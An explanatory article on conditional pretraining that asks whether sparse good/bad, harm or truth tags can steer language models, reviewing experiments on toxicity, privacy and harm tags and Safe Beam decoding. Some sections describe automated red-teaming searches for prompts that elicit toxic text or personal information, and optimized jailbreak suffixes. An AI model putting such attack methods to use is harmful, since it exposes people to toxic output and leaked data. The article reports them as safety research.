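# Can a small amount of value-labeled text steer a language model trained mostly on unlabeled text?

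## What would it mean to label a little of the training text and leave the rest?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Most of its learning happens in pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers train it on trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Almost none of that text is labeled for truth, harmlessness or quality, so the model receives an encyclopedia article and an unreliable blog post in the same form.

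Developers can add a short label, called a tag, to training text wherever they know something about its worth, and later have the trained model write under the tag they prefer. In most experiments so far, a program has judged all of the text. It is less clear what happens when only a small share is judged, which is the case that matters if few judgments can be trusted.

### Predicting the next token

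A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or a part of one. Write a text as a sequence of tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The probability of the whole text then splits into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. During pretraining, the network computes these probabilities for real text, and each training step adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. To generate text, the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it, and predicts again.

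The formula has no term for truth. A well-trained model favors true answers where most writers agree on them. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the capital of Australia. Canberra gets more probability than any other city, while Melbourne, Sydney and Perth each get some. But Canberra ranks first because most people who write about the capital get it right, and the same training favors a wrong answer when most writers give it.

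Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code as things models pick up this way. They also point out that a model prompted with poor code will probably continue with more poor code, even if the user wanted something better. Training on more reputable text does not solve the problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of Galactica, a model trained on about 48 million scientific papers, reference works and similar texts. Galactica made false claims in an authoritative tone and cited papers that do not exist, and its developers soon withdrew the public demonstration.

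Developers filter out a lot of bad text, but Korbak and colleagues argue that removing all of it damages a model's abilities, because good training text is already scarce, and that training on a narrower range of text can make the model less robust. Tagging keeps the bad text in the training data and records what kind of text it is.

### What a tag does

The CTRL model, which had 1.63 billion parameters, showed the mechanism plainly. Its developers put a "control code" in front of each stretch of training text, naming the collection it came from. Training went on as before, and the formula gained one symbol, c for the code:

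p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Horror stories followed the horror code in training, so the network learned to predict horror after it. At generation time, the user supplies the code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with screaming and a weeping spider under the horror code, and a contented four-star product review under the reviews code. Users could also request a review with a particular star rating. A star rating is close to a value label, although it rates the product rather than the prose.

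Korbak and colleagues extended tagging to value. A program scored each sentence or line of code, and a "good" or "bad" token was placed in front of it according to the score. The model then generated text starting from the good token. Training a model from the start to predict text given its tag is called conditional pretraining. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, compared the practice to the tags that websites already use, such as spoiler warnings and "not suitable for work".

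A tag can also serve as a warning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a token for potentially unsafe content into harmful passages. When their model generates text, a search procedure prefers continuations after which the model gives that token a low probability, so the tag steers the output without any user requesting it.

The idea dates from 2019 at the latest, with control codes for source and style. Preference tags followed in 2023, and that year Rallio also reported that Google had used control tokens in its PaLM 2 model. Interest revived in 2025 with tags for web addresses and for harm. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) returned to the harm token and varied when in pretraining it and other safety measures were introduced. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) studied the question in fine-tuning, the shorter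 training that comes after pretraining. Each multiple-choice question contained a cue that pointed to the right answer with a set probability and otherwise to a wrong one, so the experimenters could vary the cue's reliability.

### Source, harm and truth

Tags can record quite different things, and the differences decide who is able to supply them.

The easiest label to get is the source of a text. Web crawls keep the address of every page, so Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, could put a domain name in front of each document without any extra labeling. A domain name becomes a value label only when someone decides which domains are worth asking for, and that choice affects how well the model performs. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when a trivia site's address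 preceded the prompt, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. But because an address covers a whole site, it cannot separate the true pages of an encyclopedia from the mistaken ones.

Labels for harm or quality are judgments about the text itself. People can assign them, and small programs can often imitate people's labels well enough, because insults and sloppy formatting tend to be visible in the wording or layout. Korbak and colleagues used a classifier for toxic comments, a detector for personal information and a checker for Python's official style guide. The style checker applies written rules, but the toxicity classifier learned from comments that people had rated, so its scores reflect those raters' opinions.

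Truth is harder, since a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, collected errors that the European Union had published in its own laws and later corrected. The French text of one directive required employers to keep certain records for "at least one year", which the correction changed to "at least two years". The style of the two versions doesn't show which is right. Five models shown 59 such pairs chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version carried its date and a note of whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases. That test was easy because the note identified the correct version. The labels were also in the prompt, and Gracia did not measure the effect of putting them in training data.

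Corrections of this kind are truth labels that people have already made. Internet standards have verified errata and scientific journals issue retractions, often in a form that a program can read. Training datasets mostly lack them. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a widely used collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and in 79% of cases nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

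Outside such records, truth labels have to come from experts who check claims, or from procedures that can settle a narrow class of claims almost beyond doubt, such as formal proofs, executed computations and direct measurements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating statements as plain facts only when those procedures back them, and recording nearly everything else as something that someone said.

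In a sense, a classifier has already supplied truth labels too. Every document in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public dataset of 24 trillion tokens, has a rating for technical correctness. A model with half a billion parameters produced the ratings after training on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, and its developers evaluated it mainly by how well it agreed with other annotators. These ratings may well be useful, but a rating learned from another model's judgments differs from a checked fact, and tagging both as "true" hides the difference.

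### One percent of ten trillion

Ten trillion tokens is no longer a large corpus. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion. Labeling one percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus would mean labeling 100 billion tokens.

Reading 100 billion tokens would take one person some 2,600 years of full-time work, with no time for looking anything up. Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At the usual rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, 100 billion tokens is 75 billion words, which takes about 5.3 million hours to read at that speed. A hundred full-time readers would get through a little under 4 billion tokens in a year, about 0.04% of the corpus. Checking a claim takes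 far longer than reading it, so the share that careful people could vouch for is smaller still, probably much smaller.

This limit doesn't apply to classifiers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used a large language model to score 460,000 web pages for educational quality, trained a small classifier on most of those scores, and then ran the classifier on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 processor-hours. The ratings in *Essential-Web v1.0* took about 90,000 processor-hours, or roughly a week on 512 chips. Maini and colleagues trained their safety classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens.

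Labeling becomes expensive again when it requires a large model. *LittleLearner* (2026) set out to sort web pages by the school grade they suit. It estimated that labeling one entire educational web dataset with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, and instead labeled a subset and trained classifiers on it.

"One percent labeled" can therefore describe two very different situations. If the labels come from a classifier that takes little compute to run, stopping at 1% is a choice, because the same classifier could soon label the rest, with the same kinds of errors. If they come from people, proofs and measurements, even 1% is out of reach, and the labels are few but good. Good judges are scarce even for small jobs. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the legal errors were, but two AI systems did it instead, and a law student looked over the examples.

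Anyone with a few thousand excellent judgments can already train a classifier on them to tag the rest of the text, but the classifier's errors then go into the tags. Sparse labeling would instead put only the original judgments into pretraining and rely on the language model to extend them to the unlabeled text. This is appealing because the language model should end up far better at interpreting text than a half-billion-parameter classifier. It is still unclear whether the model will extend the judgments, and whether it will do so as intended.

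### Notation

The symbols come from positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of machine learning in which some examples are known to have a property and the status of the rest is unknown. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) illustrates this with medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

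- x is a text.
- y is the hidden property. It equals 1 if the text really is true (or harmless, or well made) and 0 if it is not, whether or not anyone has looked.
- s records labeling. It equals 1 if the text has a label and 0 if it has none.
- π = Pr(y = 1) is the base rate, the fraction of all text that has the property. Bekker and Davis write α for it.
- e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x) is the labeling propensity, the chance that a text which has the property gets a label.

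Suppose that 40% of a corpus is true, and that labelers mark only true text and never err. If their labels cover 1% of the corpus, they have labeled one true text in forty, so e(x) averages 0.025 across the true texts. It would equal 0.025 for every true text only if the labelers picked true texts at random. Real labelers are much more likely to label a true statement in a famous reference work than the same statement on a forum, just as, in Bekker and Davis's example, a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor varies with income and the severity of the symptoms.

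If x is a whole document, it may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a single y is then a crude summary. Korbak and colleagues found that their tags worked substantially better on sentences and lines than on whole documents. But shorter units mean more work for human labelers.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

If developers tag some medical texts as true and others as false, and tag nothing else, they can measure three separate things in the finished model.

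- Steering on tagged subjects: asked about medicine under the "true" tag, does the model write fewer falsehoods than it would otherwise?
- Carry-over: does the same tag help with tax law, where no training text had a tag?
- Default behavior: what does the model write when nobody supplies a tag at all, as most users never will?

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, the model might learn to associate "true" with the style of a medical journal. It would then look well steered on medicine, but its tax advice would be written like a journal article and might not be true.

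Labeling every document can make a model perform worse when it is used without labels. Gao and colleagues tagged every training document with its web address, then tested the model without addresses. It averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without addresses. Leaving a random tenth of the documents untagged raised the average to 56.4, and saving the untagged text for the last tenth of training raised it to 56.7. With addresses chosen to suit each test, that last model reached 57.2. These are single training runs, so the half-point differences may mean little, but the drop to 50.3 is unlikely to be chance.

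*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests a possible reason, based on experiments with artificial languages built from formal grammars. Models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden character of a text from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was long. They seem to have come to rely on the tag for that information.

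Sparse tagging leaves at least 99% of the text untagged, so the model gets plenty of training without tags, and this sort of damage looks unlikely. A more likely problem is that the model's default behavior does not change at all.

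## What does next-token training do with a tag that only some documents carry?

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. A few lines of algebra show that, when tags are sparse, a network can reach the lowest possible loss without any carry-over or improvement in default behavior, which is discouraging. If either happens, the cause is how networks learn.

### The ideal solution

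Write q for the probabilities that a network assigns, and p for the real frequencies in the training text. The loss on a text x is −log₂ q(x), measured in bits, and a well-predicted text costs few bits. Suppose a fraction g of documents begins with the tag "good", a fraction b begins with "bad", and the rest have no tag. Leaving aside the cost of predicting the tag itself, the average loss is

L = g · avg[−log₂ q(x | good)] + b · avg[−log₂ q(x | bad)] + (1 − g − b) · avg[−log₂ q(x | no tag)]

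Each average runs over the documents in that group, and each is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the group, the unpredictability that no network can remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when

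q(x | good) = p(x | tagged good)

q(x | no tag) = p(x | untagged)

With the tag, the ideal network reproduces whatever labelers tagged as good. Without it, the network reproduces the rest of the corpus, which is slightly worse than the whole if labelers tagged only good text. In the earlier example, where 40% of the corpus is true and labelers tag 1% of the corpus, all of it true, the ideal network's untagged output drops from 40% true to 39/99, or about 39.4%.

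No term in L connects the tagged groups with the untagged one. If labelers tagged only medical texts, a tax question after the "good" tag never occurs in training, so a network that would answer it accurately can have the same loss as one that would answer with nonsense.

Real networks connect the groups because they use the same parameters for all of them. The tag is one more token in the context, and the same weights process the rest of the text with or without it. A network with separate parameters for tagged text would have to learn to write from the tagged 1% alone. A shared network can apply what it learned about tax law from untagged text, and it may also apply what it learned about the tag from tagged medical documents. The loss formula does not determine whether it will generalize the tag in this way.

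### What unlabeled text contributes

Bayes' rule shows why the other 99% is still useful:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Here p(good | x) is the chance that text x carries the tag, and p(good) is the share of all text that does. The model learns the first factor, p(x), from unlabeled text. This factor contains nearly everything that is hard about language, including grammar, facts, styles and how arguments are structured. The model needs the tags only to learn the ratio p(good | x) / p(good), a single number for each text by which the tag multiplies its probability.

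In the example, p(good | x) is 0 for a false text and, if labelers pick at random, 0.025 for a true one. Since p(good) is 0.01, the tag makes every true text 2.5 times as probable and every false one impossible. More generally, with y, π and e(x) as before and ē for the average labeling propensity among texts that have the property, the ratio is

p(good | x) / p(good) = [Pr(y = 1 | x) / π] · [e(x) / ē]

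The first bracket reflects value. The second reflects the labelers' habits, and it equals 1 only when labelers pick at random among the good texts. If labelers are ten times less likely than average to tag true forum posts, the tag makes a true forum post a quarter as probable as before.

Some earlier systems built this division into their design. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) trained a sentence generator alongside separate classifiers for attributes such as sentiment and tense, which pushed the generator toward sentences with the requested attribute. A few hundred annotated sentences were enough, and the sentiment and tense labels could come from different datasets. Ordinary next-token training has no separate classifier, and the network learns p(x | good) directly. By Bayes' rule, a good p(x) and a simple ratio would be enough, but nothing forces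 the network to learn that solution.

### How many bits a tag is worth

Training pushes the network only weakly to use the tag. On average, knowing the tag can reduce the total loss on a document by the mutual information between tag and text, which cannot exceed the entropy of the tag. A two-way tag that is "good" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while a document of 1,000 tokens at 3 bits each has a total loss of about 3,000 bits. (Three bits is a round number. The 1.6-billion-parameter models that Gao and colleagues trained had a perplexity of about 13, or 3.7 bits per token.) On average, even a perfectly used tag therefore reduces the loss on its document by at most about one part in 3,000.

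If labelers tag 1% of documents at random, the average saving falls to at most 0.01 bit per document, one part in 300,000. The limit is higher if they don't choose at random, because the presence of a tag then carries information about the text, perhaps that it comes from a reference work. When 1% of documents are tagged, the presence or absence of a tag has an entropy of 0.08 bits. So the maximum saving from learning which kinds of text get tagged is eight times the maximum from learning which tagged texts are good.

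A truth tag lowers the prediction loss mostly on the few tokens that carry a claim. Suppose that among tagged sentences about Australia's capital, 80% name Canberra and 20% name Sydney. The tag "true" lowers the loss on the city's name by log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, and "false" lowers it by log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. The average reduction is 0.72 bits, which the network can achieve only if it has learned which city is the capital. A quality tag helps mainly with the opening words, because the wording soon reveals the quality anyway.

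Experiments with dense tagging fit these limits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with information about each document in front of 90% of the text. Quality scores did not visibly lower the training loss, and neither did labels for topic and format, whose 576 combinations can carry at most 9.2 bits per document. Full web addresses did lower it. An address often summarizes its page, and *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the drop to the network copying words from the address into its predictions.

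The network can learn to use a tag even when the tag barely lowers the average loss. The topic and format labels that left the loss unchanged still steered the finished model's writing. *Beyond URLs* also reports that with a two-digit quality score in front of each document, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion, again with little change in loss. A three-level score gave no such speed-up. Small average reductions in loss can also add up to a large total. Ten trillion tokens make ten billion 1,000-token documents, so tagging 1% of them gives 100 million tagged documents, and the tag can lower the loss on each by up to one bit. Each tagged document changes the network as much as it would if every document were tagged, but there are only a hundredth as many of them.

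Tags on sentences should affect training more than tags on documents. A 1,000-token document has about 50 sentences of 20 tokens, and 50 balanced tags could save up to 50 bits, or one part in 60. They would save that much only if each tag were independent of the others and of the earlier text. In an article that is good throughout, the first few tags make the rest predictable. This argument is a derivation, but it agrees with Korbak and colleagues' experimental finding that tags on sentences and lines steered models better than tags on documents.

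### Before the text or after it

The probability of a tag c together with a text x splits in two ways:

p(c, x) = p(c) · p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x)

If the tag comes before the text, the network learns to write text of a given kind, whereas if the tag comes after, it learns to write text as usual and then classify it. The skills differ even though an ideal network would have the same total loss with either order.

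A tag at the end of a document can't steer generation by itself, because the text is already written when the tag appears. Developers have to add a step, such as generating several texts and keeping one that the network would probably label good. If 40% of its texts are good and it classifies them perfectly, this takes 2.5 attempts on average. The search that Maini and colleagues used with their harm token works on a similar principle. Placing the tag last helps default behavior, because tagged documents still count as ordinary text up to the tag, so good documents stay in the default distribution.

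*Beyond URLs* compares the two positions. Ordinary training averaged 46.7 over nine tests. A three-level quality score raised the average slightly, to 47.1, when it came at the end of documents, but not when it came at the beginning (46.6). The two-digit score did better at the beginning (47.3) than at the end (46.8). The model that had the two-digit score last could predict it very accurately, and its developers suspect that it learned this skill at the expense of others. These gaps are small, and the nine tests measure general ability, so they are weak evidence about which position is better for steering.

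### Whether to train on the tag, and when to drop it

When the tag comes first, developers can include its own prediction in the loss or leave it out. Leaving it out, known as masking, means that the network still reads the tag but gets no credit for predicting it. With M for the tag, the two versions are

L_full = −Σ log q(Mₜ | M₍<ₜ₎) − Σ log q(xₜ | M, x₍<ₜ₎)

L_mask = −Σ log q(xₜ | M, x₍<ₜ₎)

Korbak and colleagues kept their tags in the loss, so their models learned to generate tags as well as use them. In the toxicity and privacy experiments, the researchers had to set the probability of both tags to zero during generation. Gao and colleagues, who used web addresses as tags, masked them from the loss after preliminary runs in which training on them slightly lowered test results. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose developers labeled each text with its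 type, language, domain and source. They trained the model to predict both labels and text for about 3.8 trillion tokens, then masked the labels from the loss. They hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so the rest of training could focus on predicting the text.

When sparse tags come at the start of documents, masking them from the loss loses nothing useful, because with no text before the tag, the network can learn only how often tags occur. If 1% of training documents are tagged and the tags stay in the loss, an ideal network given no tag will start 1% of its documents by writing one, then continue with text that fits it.

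When most documents are tagged, developers can drop some tags at random so that the model still works well without them. Korbak and colleagues left tags off 1% of sentences, which slightly improved their measure of general ability and barely weakened steering. Because the tags are dropped at random, the untagged examples are a representative sample of the corpus, and without a tag the model should ideally reproduce p(x), the distribution of the whole corpus. A sparsely tagged corpus resembles one with 99% of its tags dropped, but the two are equivalent only if the tagged documents were chosen at random.

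### Amplifying a weak tag

A network that handles text both with and without a tag allows a further trick, classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the tag's effect during generation. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They dropped the image's label at random during training so that one network learned both kinds of prediction. In the version for text, the model computes its next-token probabilities twice and combines them:

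log q̂(xₜ) = log q(xₜ | no tag) + γ · [log q(xₜ | good) − log q(xₜ | no tag)]

Every probability here also depends on the earlier tokens, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Setting γ = 0 ignores the tag, γ = 1 uses it normally, and a larger γ strengthens its effect. If the untagged predictions approximate p(x), then by Bayes' rule the bracketed term is the logarithm of the factor by which the next token raises or lowers the chance that the text is good. For whole texts, the corresponding target is p(x) · p(good | x)^γ.

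Guidance could matter for sparse tags, which a network may learn only weakly. Suppose a model gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 20% as Australia's capital without a tag, and 85% and 15% with "true" in front. With a guidance strength of γ = 3, Canberra rises to 92%. But guidance also amplifies every other difference between tagged and untagged text. If the tagged text was mostly journal articles, the output will sound more like a journal.

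Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the method to existing language models, with an ordinary prompt in place of a tag. The models needed no special training, because ordinary training already includes plenty of text with its beginning cut off. At γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. Following the prompt more closely evidently did not make answers more accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the model's score fell from 56.0% to 52.7% and the three larger LLaMA models also scored lower.

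There are also theoretical reasons for caution. Ho and Salimans point out that a classifier derived from a generator with Bayes' rule may not be good, especially when the generator is imperfect. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that guidance in diffusion models does not sample from the distribution that the formula suggests. Similarly, in text, rescaling at every token gives a different distribution over whole texts from the one that p(x) · p(good | x)^γ describes.

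### What a tag keeps out of default behavior

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, studied how adding context before a text changes what a model learns from that text. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on 18 medical textbooks totaling 25.7 million tokens. In one version, every document began with the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook", which they masked from the loss. They then tested the models without the sentence.

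Their reasoning starts from the identity p(x) = p(x | c) · p(c), which holds when the text makes its property c obvious. If every document in a corpus is medical, a model can reduce its loss on all of them by raising p(c), that is, by expecting medical text everywhere. If the context already shows that a document is medical, it "explains away" the topic, so raising p(c) no longer reduces the loss and only p(x | c) is left to learn.

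The measurements support this. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models much more likely to complete "The text is about" with a medical word, while fine-tuning with the context left those probabilities nearly unchanged. The two versions differed mainly in their loss on the first few tokens of a document. Beyond about 100 tokens into the textbooks, they had improved equally. The context also shrank the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient's norm was 1.13 with the context and 1.93 without it. After five passes through the textbooks, the model's predictions on general web text had moved less than half as far from the original with the context as without it, with a KL divergence of 0.036 against 0.082.

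The wording of the context hardly mattered. A random string of letters and digits worked about as well as the sentence about textbooks, even though the string had nudged the model toward words about technology before training. The model learned that the string precedes text about medicine. Gao and colleagues found something similar in pretraining, where replacing each web address with a random code left the average test result at 56.7. A tag gets its meaning from the text that follows it, so naming a tag "true" doesn't guarantee that the model will associate it with true statements.

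The results for facts differed from those for topic. On questions about the textbooks asked without the context, models trained with it reached about the same best score as models trained without it, so they could use what they had learned behind the tag even when it was absent. The ideal solution does not require this transfer, so it is direct evidence that shared parameters carry knowledge from tagged to untagged use. The transfer is welcome when the tagged text is accurate, but false claims behind a "false" tag might carry over in the same way. Zhang and colleagues caution that their corpus was small and that the effect may not hold over billions of tokens.

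Later work on fine-tuning uses the same effect on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, each preceded by an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model replied in English, in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the more strongly an instruction produces the unwanted behavior before training, the better it protects against the model learning that behavior. A tag that starts out meaningless may therefore protect less than a plain description, at least until the model has learned what follows it.

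These results suggest that tagging bad text is better for default behavior than tagging good text. A "bad" tag should limit how much bad text affects the model's behavior when the tag is absent, and a "good" tag may do the same with good text. The benefit is probably small when tags are sparse. In these fine-tuning experiments, the context preceded all the text whose influence it was meant to contain, but when only 1% of a corpus's documents are tagged, most of the bad text is still untagged and trains the default behavior directly.

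## Does tagging all of the pretraining text steer what a model writes?

Tagging all of the pretraining text does steer what a model writes when the tags record harm, style or source, and the effect is sometimes large. In the main experiments, a program or a web crawl supplied tags for all or nearly all of the text, so the results give a rough upper bound on the effect of sparser tags of the same kind. The results for default behavior are mixed, and some forms of dense tagging make it worse.

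### Good and bad tags on every sentence

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each, a tiny amount by current standards. They treated toxicity, personal information and Python style as separate tasks and used a different scoring program for each.

The researchers compared ordinary training with conditional training and four other methods that use the scores. Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same. Unlikelihood training kept the badly scored sentences and lines but trained the model to make their tokens less probable. The last two methods, both borrowed from reinforcement learning, gave well-scored segments more weight in the loss.

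They then drew 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with the same program. The average toxicity score, which is the classifier's estimated probability that a text is toxic, was 0.0141 after ordinary training. After conditional training it was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that, and it was still falling when training ended. Conditional training gave the lowest scores on toxicity and personal information, and only filtering beat it on code style. The two weighting methods helped little, and unlikelihood training made a large difference only for toxicity.

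In the toxicity and privacy tests, a single "good" tag at the beginning steered a passage of up to 128 tokens, though the clean early sentences probably helped keep the later ones clean.

Steering reduced general ability only slightly, except in code. The conditional models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the privacy model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training. These differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On programming problems, the conditional model did worse than the ordinary one. The model trained on filtered text matched the ordinary one, but only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering did the most damage of any method on privacy and code when measured by how closely a model's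 predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3 or its code-writing relative Codex.

What a "good" tag means depends on the scorer. The privacy detector flagged email addresses and credit card numbers, but also the names of people, places and organizations, and a sentence got the "good" tag only if nothing was flagged. A model steered by that tag should avoid all such names. That would prevent some leaks, but it isn't what most people mean by privacy.

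### Prompts that pull the other way

A user's prompt can push a model toward bad text even when the "good" tag comes first. Korbak and colleagues tested this with automated red-teaming, a search for prompts that provoke bad output. They started with a pool of prompts and scored each one by the average score of the model's 512 replies. They then gave another language model, InstructGPT, four prompts, drawn mostly from the successful ones, and had it write 20 similar prompts. They ran the search for ten rounds and repeated it ten times for each model and task.

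After ten rounds, the conditional models' average scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models. The most effective prompts against the ordinary toxicity model were strings of insults, which drew replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditional model. But every model's scores kept rising from round to round without clearly leveling off, so a more persistent attacker would presumably have done better.

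Searches for prompts that elicit personal information found a more effective one against the tagged model than against the ordinary model. The tagged model's worst prompt, a row of five made-up email addresses, produced replies with 0.058 items of personal information per character. The ordinary model's worst prompt, "Twitter:", produced 0.036. Each search took its own random path, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a strong pattern in the prompt can override a single tag at the beginning.

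### Introducing the tags late

The same researchers also tested whether tags have to be present from the start. They took models trained without tags on half or nine-tenths of the data and tagged only the rest, about 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. On the privacy task, the model with tags throughout wrote 0.0013 items of personal information per character, or about one in every 770 characters. With tags in the second half only, the figure was 0.0018, and with tags in the last tenth it was 0.0023. The model tagged throughout also wrote clearly less toxic text. Red-teaming widened the difference. It took ten rounds of attack to bring the model tagged throughout to the privacy score that a late-tagged model had after one.

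Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behavior from the outset works better than learning bad behavior and then trying to unlearn it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model tagged late has also seen fewer tags. Adding two unfamiliar tokens to a half-trained model also noticeably lowered its scores for both behavior and ability over the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter runs. The researchers link good behavior to the amount of feedback a model receives in training. If they are right, sparse tagging is at a disadvantage whether it begins early or late.

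### A harm tag scattered through the text

In 2025, Maini and colleagues used tagging to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers rated the training text for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers inserted a warning tag at random positions in each passage the classifiers flagged as unsafe, until tags made up about 5% of the passage's length. They left safe text untagged. Tagging at 5% gave better results than at 3% or 10%.

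Scattering the tags turns the model into a running harm detector. The tag can appear at any point in a flagged passage, so an ideal network predicts it with probability

q(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 · Pr(flagged | text so far)

The model's probability for the tag is then a measure of how harmful the text looks at that point. During generation, a procedure called Safe Beam uses this number to choose among continuations. It is a version of beam search, in which a model develops several candidate texts in parallel, and each step goes as follows:

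1. The model extends each of its k current texts with each of the N most probable next tokens, which makes k × N candidates.
2. For each candidate, the model looks one token ahead and computes the probability that the harm tag would come next.
3. The procedure discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. From the remaining half, it keeps the k most probable texts and repeats the process.

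At the end, it returns the most probable text that is left.

The procedure compares candidates with one another instead of using a fixed limit for harm. This helps because, with scattered tags, the probability of a tag can fall as an answer gets longer. A flagged passage would reach its hundredth token without a tag only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a long stretch without tags is evidence of safety, and an ideal network would give the tag a lower and lower probability even during a harmful answer. This affects all candidates about equally because they have the same length, so their ranking should stay the same. The drawback is that the procedure discards half of the candidates at every step even when all of them are harmless, and keeps half even when all of them are harmful.

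The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, and ran their main test after two more rounds of training. The first round was instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and here also to refuse harmful ones. It brought every model's rate close to zero. The second was fine-tuning on ordinary math problems, which raised the rate to 38.8% in a model with standard pretraining.

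Most of the improvement came from rewriting and adding text rather than from tags. Rewriting harmful text in an explanatory style reduced the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals then reduced it to 25.1%, and adding text about why certain behavior is harmful, to 20.0%. The tag and Safe Beam together lowered it to 8.4%. This is a large further drop, but Safe Beam takes much more computation than ordinary generation because the model has to evaluate every candidate one token ahead.

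The timing of the tag mattered here as well. When the researchers added it only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, the attack success rate was about 30% after the math problems, compared with about 8% when the tag had been there throughout pretraining. This agrees with the results from the 124-million-parameter models. It also adds something new, since the harm tag kept working after later training that had nothing to do with safety. (The researchers did put some tagged examples into instruction tuning so that the model would not forget what the tag meant.)

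### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a direct test of timing that held model size, interventions and training length (600 billion tokens) constant. The interventions were rewritten text, refusals and tagged harmful text, introduced at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until they were introduced, the models trained only on safe text.

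The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary decoding, the safest models before any further training were those whose interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With Safe Beam, starting at the beginning was best, and remained best after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on math. With ordinary decoding, the best start after math fine-tuning was at about 20%.

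A plausible reason for the difference is that Safe Beam needs accurate tag probabilities, and a model that has seen the tag throughout training has had more training in predicting it. Linear classifiers trained to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations worked best when tagged text had been present from the start, which fits this explanation.

In one test, however, Safe Beam was considerably more robust in the models that started at 20% or 60%. This test attacked the models with optimized suffixes, which are strings of characters that a program tunes until a particular model complies with a harmful request. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to these attacks.

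The other interventions started at the same time as tagging, and models that started earlier saw more of all of them, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of tags. The experimenters point out that more intervention data did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount of data can't fully explain the results. Under Safe Beam, models that saw the tag early refused slightly more harmless requests, but gave more helpful answers when they didn't refuse.

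### Web addresses and quality scores

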